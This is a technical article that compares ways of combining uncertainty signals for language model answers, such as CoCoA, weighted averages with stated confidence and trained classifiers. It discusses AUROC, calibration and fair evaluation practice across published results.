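| Confidence from the answer | Confidence from the samples | Product of uncertainties (low is safe) | Average confidence (high is safe) | Product of confidences (high is safe) |
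|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

All three rules rank the first answer highest, but they order the last two differently. The product of uncertainties ranks the answer with conflicting signals higher, the product of confidences ranks the answer with two moderate signals higher, and the average gives them the same score.

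At least when CoCoA uses sequence probability, its leniency does less harm than this suggests, because expected agreement is at least as high as that probability. If the model gives an exact sequence a probability of 0.9, about 90% of samples at temperature 1 will repeat it, so expected agreement is at least 0.9. The conflict in the last row of the table can therefore arise only by chance in a small sample set. The reverse conflict, high agreement with low sequence probability, is common. It usually means that the model has many ways to phrase an answer it gives consistently, so treating the answer as safe is often right.

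This guarantee doesn't hold for perplexity. A 50-token answer with an average token probability of 0.98 has a sequence probability of 0.36, so up to 64% of the samples could contradict it. The perplexity version of $u$ is 0.02, so the product is at most 0.013. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.9, which 10% of the samples contradict, scores 0.011. The two scores are nearly the same, though disagreement may be six times as high for the first answer.

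A different problem arises when all the samples match the graded answer, because the product is then 0 whatever the answer's probability. An answer with a true probability of 0.7 gets five matching samples 17% of the time. Its product is then lower than the 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 for an answer with a probability of 0.95 when one of five samples differs. Vashurin and colleagues avoid most exact zeros by using a similarity model that returns any value between 0 and 1. But small errors near zero then matter a great deal, because a fall in disagreement from 0.02 to 0.01 halves the product, just as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 does.

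Like entropy, the product misses mistakes that the model repeats in every sample.

A factor also has almost no effect on a product if it stays close to 1. Vashurin and colleagues tried $1 - P$ in place of the negative logarithm and describe the results as similar, which is true for short answers but not for summaries. Whole summaries have such low probabilities that $1 - P$ is almost exactly 1 for all of them, so the product is nearly the same as disagreement alone. On XSUM, a set of news articles to summarise in one sentence, this version gets 0.031 for Llama, close to the 0.024 for disagreement alone, while the logarithmic version gets 0.378.

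### Results by task and model

The next table compares the sequence-probability version of CoCoA with its two parts, again for greedy answers. The last column is the product's lead over the better part. The question answering figures are averages over four datasets, and the translation figures are averages over two.

| Task | Model | Disagreement | Sequence probability | Product | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
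| Question answering | Llama | 0.437 | 0.409 | 0.451 | 0.014 |
| Question answering | Mistral | 0.471 | 0.475 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Question answering | Falcon | 0.494 | 0.475 | 0.511 | 0.017 |
| Translation | Llama | 0.421 | 0.399 | 0.519 | 0.098 |
| Translation | Mistral | 0.392 | 0.383 | 0.497 | 0.105 |
| Translation | Falcon | 0.416 | 0.356 | 0.505 | 0.089 |
| Summarisation | Llama | 0.024 | 0.328 | 0.378 | 0.050 |
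| Summarisation | Mistral | 0.051 | 0.287 | 0.330 | 0.043 |
| Summarisation | Falcon | 0.226 | 0.201 | 0.257 | 0.031 |

The product leads in every row, by about 0.10 in translation but only 0.02 in question answering. Vashurin and colleagues ran each experiment once and give no error bars, so the smaller leads are uncertain. They argue that their 21 combinations of model and dataset amount to 21 independent runs. This supports the product's overall lead, but we still don't know how much a single figure would change with new samples.

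For question answering, the average also hides a mixed record. These are the separate results for Llama:

| Dataset | Disagreement | Sequence probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.375 | 0.277 | 0.349 |
| TriviaQA | 0.614 | 0.526 | 0.597 |
| MMLU | 0.391 | 0.508 | 0.485 |
| GSM8K | 0.368 | 0.324 | 0.372 |

The product beats both parts only on GSM8K, by just 0.004. It has the highest average because disagreement does badly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and sequence probability does badly elsewhere. A tester who knew which part to use for each dataset would average 0.466, compared with 0.451 for the product. For Falcon, the two averages are nearly equal, at 0.509 and 0.511. On short answers, then, CoCoA is mainly useful when the tester doesn't know which part to use.

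On MMLU, the product does worse than sequence probability for all three models and for the larger Gemma 3 12B (0.617 against 0.630). When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, it has only one wording, so sequence probability measures the model's confidence in it exactly. Disagreement among the samples adds a noisy estimate of the same confidence.

Vashurin and colleagues measure similarity with a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. When they compared alternatives, an entailment classifier did better on question answering, by about 0.02 for both Llama and Mistral, which is roughly as much as the product gains over the better of the two scores it combines. The sentence-similarity model did better on translation. CoCoA users should therefore choose the similarity measure for the task instead of taking the default.

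Semantic density, a rival score published in 2024, estimates how closely the model's possible answers cluster around the graded one. With GPT-4o as the grader, it does slightly better than the sequence-probability product on one dataset, TriviaQA, where its AUROC for Llama is 0.855 compared with 0.847. But on CoQA it gets only 0.540, compared with 0.700 for the product.

### How the grader can reverse the choice of version

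When the graded answer is the most probable sample, the perplexity version of CoCoA seems much better than the sequence-probability version. Over the four question-answering datasets, it averages 0.571 against 0.484 for Llama, and 0.647 against 0.529 for Falcon. Disagreement alone also does better than the sequence-probability version for all three models.

Nearly all of this comes from GSM8K. Without it, the sequence-probability product beats disagreement for every model, averaging 0.474 against 0.449 for Llama. Vashurin and colleagues graded the same kind of answer on GSM8K in two ways, by automatic comparison with the reference answer and with GPT-4o.

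| Model | Sequence-probability product, automatic match | Perplexity product, automatic match | Sequence-probability product, GPT-4o | Perplexity product, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.513 | 0.924 | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Mistral | 0.562 | 0.937 | 0.550 | 0.091 |
| Falcon | 0.498 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.128 |

The perplexity version looks close to perfect when automatic matching grades the answers and nearly useless when GPT-4o does. A ratio of 1.000 means that the score ranked the answers as well as the correctness labels could, which is hard to believe of an uncertainty score on maths problems. Perhaps the automatic match accepted only replies in a certain format, and perplexity differed between those replies and the rest. GPT-4o's labels have errors too, but the first two columns are not a good reason to choose the perplexity version.

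### Predicting disagreement instead of sampling

CoCoA needs several samples for every question. Vashurin and colleagues also offer CoCoA Light, a version that needs less computation. It uses a small neural network to predict the disagreement from the language model's average middle-layer activations while the model produces the greedy answer. The network is trained on disagreement measured with real samples, and its prediction replaces the measured disagreement in the product.

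Training requires sampled answers to the training questions but no correctness labels. The training sets contained 10,000 questions each for CoQA and TriviaQA, 2,500 to 3,000 for GSM8K, and 1,461 for MMLU. After training, each new question requires only the greedy answer, but the user must have access to the model's activations and token probabilities.

| Question answering | Llama | Mistral | Falcon |
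|---|---|---|---|
| Measured disagreement | 0.437 | 0.471 | 0.494 |
| Predicted disagreement | 0.390 | 0.444 | 0.427 |
| Product with measured disagreement | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| Product with predicted disagreement | 0.449 | 0.503 | 0.492 |

Predicted disagreement is clearly worse than sampled disagreement on its own, but using it in the product loses almost nothing for Llama and Mistral. In translation, the product with predicted disagreement does better for Falcon, scoring 0.514 against 0.505. One possible reason is that a prediction learned from thousands of questions doesn't have the random error of a small sample set. The training questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, so performance could be worse on unfamiliar kinds of question.

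### Weighted averages with the model's own assessment

Many commercial models return text without the token probabilities that CoCoA needs. A tester can still measure sample agreement, $A$, and can ask the model how confident it is in its answer, which gives a second number, $V$. The simplest combination is a weighted average:

$$C = wA + (1 - w)V.$$

BSDetector, a method by Chen and Mueller (2024), has this additive form and combines the consistency of the samples with the model's self-reported confidence. Vashurin and colleagues object that it depends on the model's ability to judge itself and that someone has to choose the weight.

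Suppose the toy model claims a confidence of 0.9 for whichever answer the tester shows it, and the weight on agreement is 0.7. Lyon then gets 0.7 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.42, and Paris gets 0.7 × 0.575 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.67. The order is right because the stated confidence adds the same 0.27 to both. But if the model claimed 0.9 for Lyon and only 0.05 for Paris, both would score 0.42, because the self-assessment would cancel out the evidence from the samples.

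The choice of weight can decide the ranking. Suppose one answer has an agreement of 0.2 and a stated confidence of 0.9, and another has 0.6 and 0.4. With a weight of 0.7 on agreement, the second answer scores higher, by 0.54 to 0.41. With a weight of 0.3, the first scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.46. The order changes at a weight of about 0.56, and the tester can't determine from the two answers which order is right. A product has no explicit weight but involves a similar choice, because raising either factor to a power can change the ranking.

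An average also lets a high value make up for a very low one. With a weight of 0.7 on agreement, an answer that no sample supports scores 0.30 if the model claims to be certain of it, while an answer that 40% of the samples support scores 0.28 if the model claims no confidence. Multiplying the two confidences would give both answers 0. Multiplying the uncertainties, as CoCoA does, would be worse, because stated confidence, unlike sequence probability, doesn't guarantee any minimum agreement among the samples, and a model that claims to be certain could make any answer look safe.

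The absolute difference between $A$ and $V$ measures whether the two sources conflict, not whether the answer is likely to be right. It is 0 when both are 0.9 and also when both are 0.1, so it can't replace their average. It could still be useful as an additional warning, because the choice of weight matters when the difference is large.

The right weight for the self-assessment depends heavily on the model. P(True) was close to useless for the base models that Vashurin and colleagues tested, with a prediction-rejection ratio of −0.064 for Llama and −0.029 for Mistral on question answering. Giving such a score any weight mostly adds noise. Newer instruction-trained models can do much better. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.895 for GPT-4.1's confidence in its answers to SciQ, a set of multiple-choice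 science questions, compared with 0.653 for the best of three sample-based scores.

If self-assessment is poor and token probabilities are unavailable, only the samples are left to use. Xiao (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, proposes scores that aggregate similarities between generated answers and need no labelled data. These scores could outperform the closest baselines in tests on question answering, summarisation and writing database queries.

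### Training a classifier to weigh the scores

With enough labelled answers, a tester can fit the weights instead of guessing them. Mbacke and colleagues argue that the labels are usually available anyway, because nobody should deploy an uncertainty score without first testing it on labelled data. They use part of that data to train a classifier that predicts whether an answer is right:

1. Have the model answer a set of questions, and grade each answer.
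2. Divide the questions into a reference set and a training set.
3. For each training question, compute several existing uncertainty scores.
4. Find the 20 most similar questions in the reference set, and record whether the model answered each one correctly and how similar it is.
5. Train a classifier to predict the correctness label from all these numbers.

The fourth step yields 44 numbers: 20 correctness labels, 20 similarities, and the mean and standard deviation of each group. The classifier uses them to estimate whether the model tends to do well on this kind of question, which can't be learned by sampling more answers to a single question. For a new question, the program computes the same scores, looks up the neighbours and runs the classifier, all of which takes little time compared with generating the answers.

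Mbacke and colleagues train two kinds of classifier. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability. A penalty on large weights sets many of them to zero. A random forest averages many decision trees and can learn to use one score differently depending on another, such as relying on stated confidence only when the samples agree. The researchers report the better of the two classifiers for each dataset, which slightly favours their method, though they also report the best of three for the sample-based scores.

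The graded answer was the greedy one, and the sample-based scores were computed from 20 more answers sampled at temperature 1. The next table shows AUROC averaged over three sizes of GPT-4.1, OpenAI's model family from 2025. The third and fourth columns are existing scores, and the last two are trained classifiers that also use the neighbours.

| Dataset | Labelled questions | Stated confidence | Best sample-based score | Classifier with stated confidence | Classifier with both |
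|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSense QA | 8,000 | 0.689 | 0.662 | 0.699 | 0.740 |
| Natural Questions | 10,000 | 0.717 | 0.728 | 0.736 | 0.775 |
| SciQ | 8,000 | 0.834 | 0.691 | 0.843 | 0.876 |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 0.639 | 0.761 | 0.659 | 0.774 |

The full classifier beats the better of the two existing scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.032 on average. In the exception, GPT-4.1 mini on SimpleQA, it is behind by 0.004. It also beats the better score in all three tests with Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, though by only 0.004 on SciQ.

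Most of the gain comes from using both sources of confidence. Adding labels and neighbours to stated confidence alone gains only 0.015 on average, and including the sample-based scores gains another 0.057. Stated confidence was better in five of the six multiple-choice tests, and the sample-based scores were better in five of the six tests with open questions. An unfitted average of the two would need no labels, so it would be useful to know how well it performs.

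Testers can also use labels to turn a score into a probability. Expected calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. For GPT-4.1 on Natural Questions, it is 0.322 for stated confidence, 0.029 for the classifier, and 0.016 for stated confidence rescaled with a single fitted parameter. Over the twelve combinations, the classifier has the lower error in six, the rescaled confidence in five, and they tie in one. A tester who only needs better-calibrated numbers may not need the classifier. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't improve AUROC.

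We can learn little from the comparison with APRICOT, an earlier trained method. APRICOT predicts correctness from numerical representations of the question and answer, and here its AUROC is between 0.41 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. On SciQ its calibration error reaches 0.966, which is possible only if it predicts almost certain failure for answers that are nearly all correct. Mbacke and colleagues used APRICOT's default settings, and a failure this extreme suggests a problem with the setup more than a weakness in the idea.

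### What the classifier still misses

The three sample-based scores in this classifier are semantic entropy and two other measures of how much a set of answers varies. They do not include sequence probability or sample agreement. Neither these scores nor the neighbours rate the greedy answer itself. Only stated confidence does, although the sample-based scores may change slightly if the set includes the greedy answer. Adding sample agreement would give the classifier a second rating of the greedy answer without further calls to the language model, since the samples already exist.

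Transferring the classifier to new data is harder. Mbacke and colleagues train a separate one for each dataset and list this as a limitation of the method. They also found that which type of classifier worked better varied by task. On a new subject, the 20 nearest questions may still be far away. A weight that suits multiple-choice questions may also not suit open ones, given how differently the two sources performed.

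Calibration can fail even if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Suppose a classifier is trained on questions that the model answers correctly 80% of the time, then applied to questions it answers correctly 40% of the time. The odds of a right answer fall from 4:1 to 2:3, a factor of six. If the scores of right answers and of wrong answers are distributed as before, AUROC doesn't change. But an answer that the classifier rates at 0.90, or odds of 9:1, now has odds of only 1.5:1, a probability of 0.60. Re-estimating the overall accuracy from a modest set of labels in the new subject could correct this shift. Correcting the classifier's weights would take more labels, and the classifier would still inherit any mistakes the grader makes.

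### Choosing among them

| Method | Access needed | Answers per new question | Labelled answers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoA | Token probabilities | The graded answer and several samples | None | One low factor makes a doubtful answer look safe |
| CoCoA Light | Token probabilities and activations | The graded answer only | None, but samples for thousands of training questions | Predicted disagreement may be wrong on unfamiliar questions |
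| Weighted average | Text only | The graded answer, several samples and a self-assessment | None, unless the tester fits the weight | An overconfident self-assessment outweighs the samples |
| Trained classifier with sample-based scores | Text only | 21 answers and a self-assessment | Thousands in the published tests | Weights and probabilities may not suit another dataset |
| Trained classifier without them | Text only | The graded answer and a self-assessment | Thousands in the published tests | Little gain over stated confidence alone |

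CoCoA is a reasonable default for translation and summarisation when token probabilities are available but labels are not. For multiple-choice questions, sequence probability works better and takes less compute. When only the model's text is available, averaging the two scores is the simplest place to start, provided the tester has checked on a few hundred answers that the model's self-assessment is somewhat informative.

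Those few hundred labels would also be enough to fit a small logistic regression on two or three scores, such as sample agreement and stated confidence. The 44 neighbour features need far more data, because each new question must have close neighbours in the reference set. In either case, the tester has to keep some labelled answers out of the fitting, because a classifier can score well on the answers it was fitted to by memorising them.

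## Testing whether a combination improves on its parts

A combined score can look better than its parts for reasons unrelated to combining them. The tester may have graded a different answer, drawn more samples, or used a better method for comparing meanings. A fair test changes only the score:

1. Choose one graded answer per question, grade it once, and use that label for every score.
2. Before computing any AUROC, write down whether a high value of each score means uncertain or confident.
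3. Test each component on its own. Add answer length and the entropy of a set that includes the graded answer as baselines.
4. Give every sample-based score the same number of answers. If one score uses ten samples and the graded answer, plain entropy should get eleven samples.
5. Report AUROC for covered questions, uncovered questions and all questions.
6. Compute a paired bootstrap interval for the difference between the combination and each component.

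Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.43 into 0.57, so a tester who chooses the direction after seeing the results can make a score look better than it is. On a test with 36 right answers and 60 wrong ones, a score that is pure noise has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 0.06. A tester who picked the better direction afterwards would report 0.55 on average. The direction needs particular care with the label-confidence-aware log ratio, because *Label-Confidence-Aware Uncertainty Quantification in Natural Language Generation* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses opposite formulas for it in its first and rewritten versions.

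A paired bootstrap draws questions at random with replacement until it has as many as the original set, then computes both scores' AUROCs on that draw and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the 95% interval. Both scores rate the same answers, so an easy draw tends to raise both AUROCs, and much of this shared variation cancels in the difference. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard error of 0.019, compared with 0.042 if the errors were independent. The two AUROCs' separate intervals can therefore overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero.

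### A gain that comes from the graded answer

Suppose a tester draws five samples for each of four questions. The combined score is the entropy plus the negative log-probability of the graded answer.

| Samples in each group | Entropy | Greedy answer | Combined score, greedy | Majority answer | Combined score, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Right | 0.29 | Right | 0.29 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | Wrong | 2.01 | Right | 1.01 |
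| 3, 2 | 0.67 | Right | 2.28 | Wrong | 1.59 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | Wrong | 2.94 | Wrong | 2.94 |

Entropy and the combined score both have an AUROC of 0.75 on the greedy answers and 1 on the majority answers, so the combination does not improve on entropy. A researcher who took entropy's AUROC on the greedy answers from an older paper, then measured the combined score on the majority answers, would wrongly report a gain of 0.25.

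Published comparisons can have the same problem. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested several scores with Llama 3.2 3B. On TriviaQA, the model's accuracy is 51% in the rows for agreement among samples and 61% in the rows for sequence probability and CoCoA, so the scores can't all have been computed on the same answers. CoCoA also used ten samples, while agreement used five.

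### How the target and the controls change the result

Some programs answer easy questions with a small model and pass hard ones to a larger, more expensive model. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested whether the small model's semantic entropy could be used to choose which questions to pass on. The small model was the version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and the larger was the version with 12 billion. The test used 250 GSM8K questions, with ten samples per question. The graded answer was the small model's majority answer. The combined score gives equal weight to entropy and to token uncertainty, which is the average negative log-probability of an answer's tokens.

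The table gives AUROC for three targets. The difficulty score is the number of calculation steps in the reference solution.

| Score | Small model wrong | Small model wrong, large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.734 | 0.639 |
| Token uncertainty | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.490 |
| Combined | 0.852 | 0.749 | 0.608 |
| Difficulty | 0.649 | 0.522 | 0.633 |

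The combination does worse than entropy by 0.019 on the first target and better by 0.015 on the second. Pishehvar and colleagues give an interval for each score but not for the differences, so neither difference is well established.

Entropy does worse on the second target because the larger model corrects the small one on only 20% of the questions. Both models fail on another 43%, and the small model may be just as uncertain about those. If entropy couldn't distinguish the two kinds of failure at all, its AUROC on this target would be about 0.67. The measured AUROC was 0.734 in the main run and 0.682 in a second run with new samples.

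In another test, on 96 artificial arithmetic problems, the difficulty score detected the small model's errors about as well as semantic entropy did. The score is the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, so it doesn't need a language model. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another, and the difficulty score had 0.839 and 0.830. On GSM8K, entropy's AUROC was 0.22 higher than the difficulty score's, even though the difficulty score there uses the reference solution.

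The arithmetic problems also show why each component needs its own test. The combination had an AUROC of about 0.75, far above the 0.43 that token uncertainty had in both runs, but entropy alone did better than the combination. An earlier pilot with 15 problems had given the combination an AUROC of 1.000.

The two arithmetic runs used the same problems and models, so the change from 0.830 to 0.867 came from drawing new samples, which also changed two correctness labels. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore treat differences below about 0.04 as noise. One pair of runs is weak evidence for that threshold, and one AUROC changed by 0.052 in the second GSM8K run. An ordinary bootstrap over questions misses this variation because it reuses the same samples. To include it, a tester could draw several sample sets per question and pick one at random in each bootstrap repetition.

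Whether combining helps can depend on the number of samples. When detecting the small model's errors on GSM8K, the combination scored 0.013 higher than entropy with three samples but 0.043 lower with ten. The majority answer's accuracy also rose from 31% to 39%, so the correctness labels changed along with the scores. Grading a fixed greedy answer would have kept the labels the same.

Samples also cost money. If an answer costs 1 from the small model and $\gamma$ from the large one, drawing $k$ samples from the small model and passing a share $r$ of the questions to the large one costs $k + r\gamma$ per question, compared with $\gamma$ for always using the large model. If $\gamma$ is taken as 12, the ratio of the models' parameter counts, ten samples and a share of 56% cost 16.7, which is more than always using the large model. With five samples and a share of 40%, using the combined score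 cost 9.8 and gave an accuracy of 50.8%, compared with 12 and 48.4% for the large model alone.

### Mistakes in comparing meanings

The reliability of sample agreement depends on the rule for deciding whether two answers match. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common rules on sets of 1,000 pairs. An entailment model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence about the French capital. A general-purpose sentence encoder made the opposite mistake, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs made up of a correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed.

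Suppose the graded answer and all five samples mean Paris, but two samples are long sentences. If the rule puts those two in a separate group, agreement falls from 1 to 0.6 and entropy rises from 0 to 0.67. Now suppose three samples are Paris and two are Madrid. If the rule merges them, agreement rises from 0.6 to 1 and entropy falls from 0.67 to 0. CoCoA's product would then be 0 whether the graded answer is Paris or Madrid.

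Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement encoder on answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to questions not used in their tests. A judge model marked each answer right or wrong, and the encoder was trained to place right answers to the same question close together and wrong answers farther from right ones. The encoder receives the question along with each answer, so it can learn which part of the answer matters.

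They tested it on 18 pairings of six models and six datasets, three of them with questions about images. In the main tests they graded the greedy answer, and they reached the same conclusions when they repeated the tests with labels from a majority vote over the samples. Changing only the comparison rule raised semantic entropy's average AUROC in the main tests from 0.610 to 0.726. This gain of 0.116 is more than three times the gain of Mbacke and colleagues' trained classifier over the better of two existing scores. So if a new combination uses a better comparison rule, the baselines have to be tested with the same rule.

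The gain may be smaller against a stronger baseline. The semantic entropy baseline scored only 0.577 on TriviaQA, while Ilia and Aziz measured 0.76 on the same dataset with a different model. The training also never pulls two matching wrong answers together. If the encoder scatters paraphrases of wrong answers more than paraphrases of right ones, it partly detects errors instead of measuring agreement. Hoche and colleagues report that it does group identical wrong answers, which is reassuring but doesn't show that it groups paraphrases of wrong answers equally well.

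Pishehvar and colleagues had a similar problem with a question about the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added different invented details, and the entropy was close to its maximum. They fixed this by extracting a short final answer from each sample before comparing them. Adding the question to each answer made their entailment model less accurate, although it helped the encoder that Hoche and colleagues had trained on inputs of that form. Testers should check some of the groups by hand before trusting either rule.

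### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks answers, so it can't show whether the score's values work as probabilities. If a model is right 60% of the time and a score gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, the score is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. If another score gives every right answer 0.2 and every wrong one 0.1, its AUROC is 1, but it is badly calibrated because answers given a confidence of 0.2 are always right.

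To compute expected calibration error, a program sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. If a bin has an average confidence of 80% but only 60% of its answers are right, the gap is 0.2. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Hobelsberger and colleagues report both measures:

| Dataset | AUROC, sequence probability | AUROC, CoCoA | Calibration error, sequence probability | Calibration error, CoCoA |
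|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.673 | 0.687 | 0.203 | 0.160 |
| SQuAD | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
| GSM8K | 0.838 | 0.786 | 0.104 | 0.081 |

CoCoA has the lower calibration error on three datasets, but its average AUROC is slightly lower (0.790 versus 0.797). On GSM8K it is better calibrated but clearly worse at ranking answers. The two scores' accuracies differ by at most one percentage point, so the graded answers were probably much the same. Without paired intervals, the small AUROC gaps are weak evidence of a difference in ranking, especially on SQuAD, where only 34 answers were wrong.

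The calibration errors depend partly on how Hobelsberger and colleagues converted the scores into confidences. In each test set, they gave the least uncertain answer a confidence of 1 and the 98th percentile of uncertainty a confidence of 0, with a linear scale in between. With a minimum uncertainty of 0, an answer with an uncertainty of 1 would get a confidence of 0.8 if that percentile were 5 and 0.9 if it were 10. Adding harder questions to the test set would therefore change that answer's confidence. Hoche and colleagues instead fit the conversion on separate data, in the same way for every score, which makes the comparison fairer.

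A user who accepts only confident answers also needs to know the error rate among those answers. Two scores with the same AUROC can have very different error rates among the accepted answers. The table sorts four right and four wrong answers from least to most uncertain.

| Score | Order of answers | AUROC | Wrong among the first three | Wrong among the first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wrong, right, right, right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
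| Second | Right, right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong, right | 0.75 | 0 | 2 |

The second score is safer for someone who accepts three answers, and the first is safer for someone who accepts five. With CoCoA, accepting only answers with a confidence above 0.8 raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 61% to 87% and kept 53% of the answers. The same threshold left an error rate of 13% on TriviaQA but 4% on SQuAD, so a threshold chosen on one dataset may not suit another. Hobelsberger and colleagues don't report the same figures for sequence probability, so we can't tell whether the combination caused the improvement. To compare the scores directly, one could set each score's threshold to accept the same share of answers, then count the errors.

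### Wrong answers that look certain

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a wrong answer, and all ten samples agree with that answer. Many right answers have the same two values. No product, average or trained classifier that uses only those values can separate the wrong answer from the right ones, because the inputs are identical. At best, a classifier can learn what share of such answers is right.

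This limits AUROC however the tester combines the signals. If a share $w$ of the wrong answers has the same distribution of values as the right answers, pairs that include those answers contribute 0.5 on average. Even if the score orders every other pair correctly, AUROC can't exceed $1 - w/2$, which is 0.8 when $w = 0.4$.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors repeated across samples remain as frequent or become more frequent as models grow. Four kinds of detector performed poorly on these errors, while a classifier that used a second model did better. A second model can help because it may not make the same mistake.

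The original model's internal activations can also help. *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA with Qwen2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 0.94 for a classifier trained on the same model's activations. Elsewhere the paper gives a range of 0.77 to 0.92 for such classifiers without naming the models.

The classifiers had two advantages over entropy. They used the activations, and they were trained on correctness labels. An older method that uses activations without labels reached 0.80 on Qwen2-7B, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the activations. But the same method reached only 0.54 on GPT-2, the smallest model in the comparison.

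The classifiers also had an easier task than in real use, because they rated right and wrong answers supplied with the dataset instead of answers the model had written. Entropy depends only on the question, so it would score exactly 0.5 on matched pairs of right and wrong answers. The reported 0.58 must therefore come from a different set-up, and the gap between 0.58 and 0.94 isn't a clean measure of what activations add.

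The advantage mostly disappears on ordinary questions. Asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true gave AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.95 on three other datasets, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for a simple classifier based on activations. Classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred poorly to those datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.66 for Qwen2-7B. Training on several datasets raised the average to 0.905. Catching confident errors this way requires labelled examples from varied sources and access to the model's activations.

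### Which models the evidence covers

The tests in this section mostly used models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. Hobelsberger and colleagues used a single model with 3 billion parameters, and the classifiers in *The Confidence Manifold* used models with at most 14 billion. Mbacke and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, but their method used only its text, so we can learn little from their test about combinations that need token probabilities.

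Long reasoning could make those combinations harder to use. If the tokens in a model's working have an average probability of 0.99, another 110 of them would cut the sequence probability by about two-thirds, as much as if the final answer's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.3. Correcting for length might not help. Pishehvar and colleagues suspect that harder problems lead to longer working full of predictable words, which would make average token uncertainty lowest where the answer is least reliable, but they haven't tested this. A tester could score only the final answer's tokens if the model's interface returns their probabilities, but the model may give those tokens a high probability simply because they follow from mistaken working.
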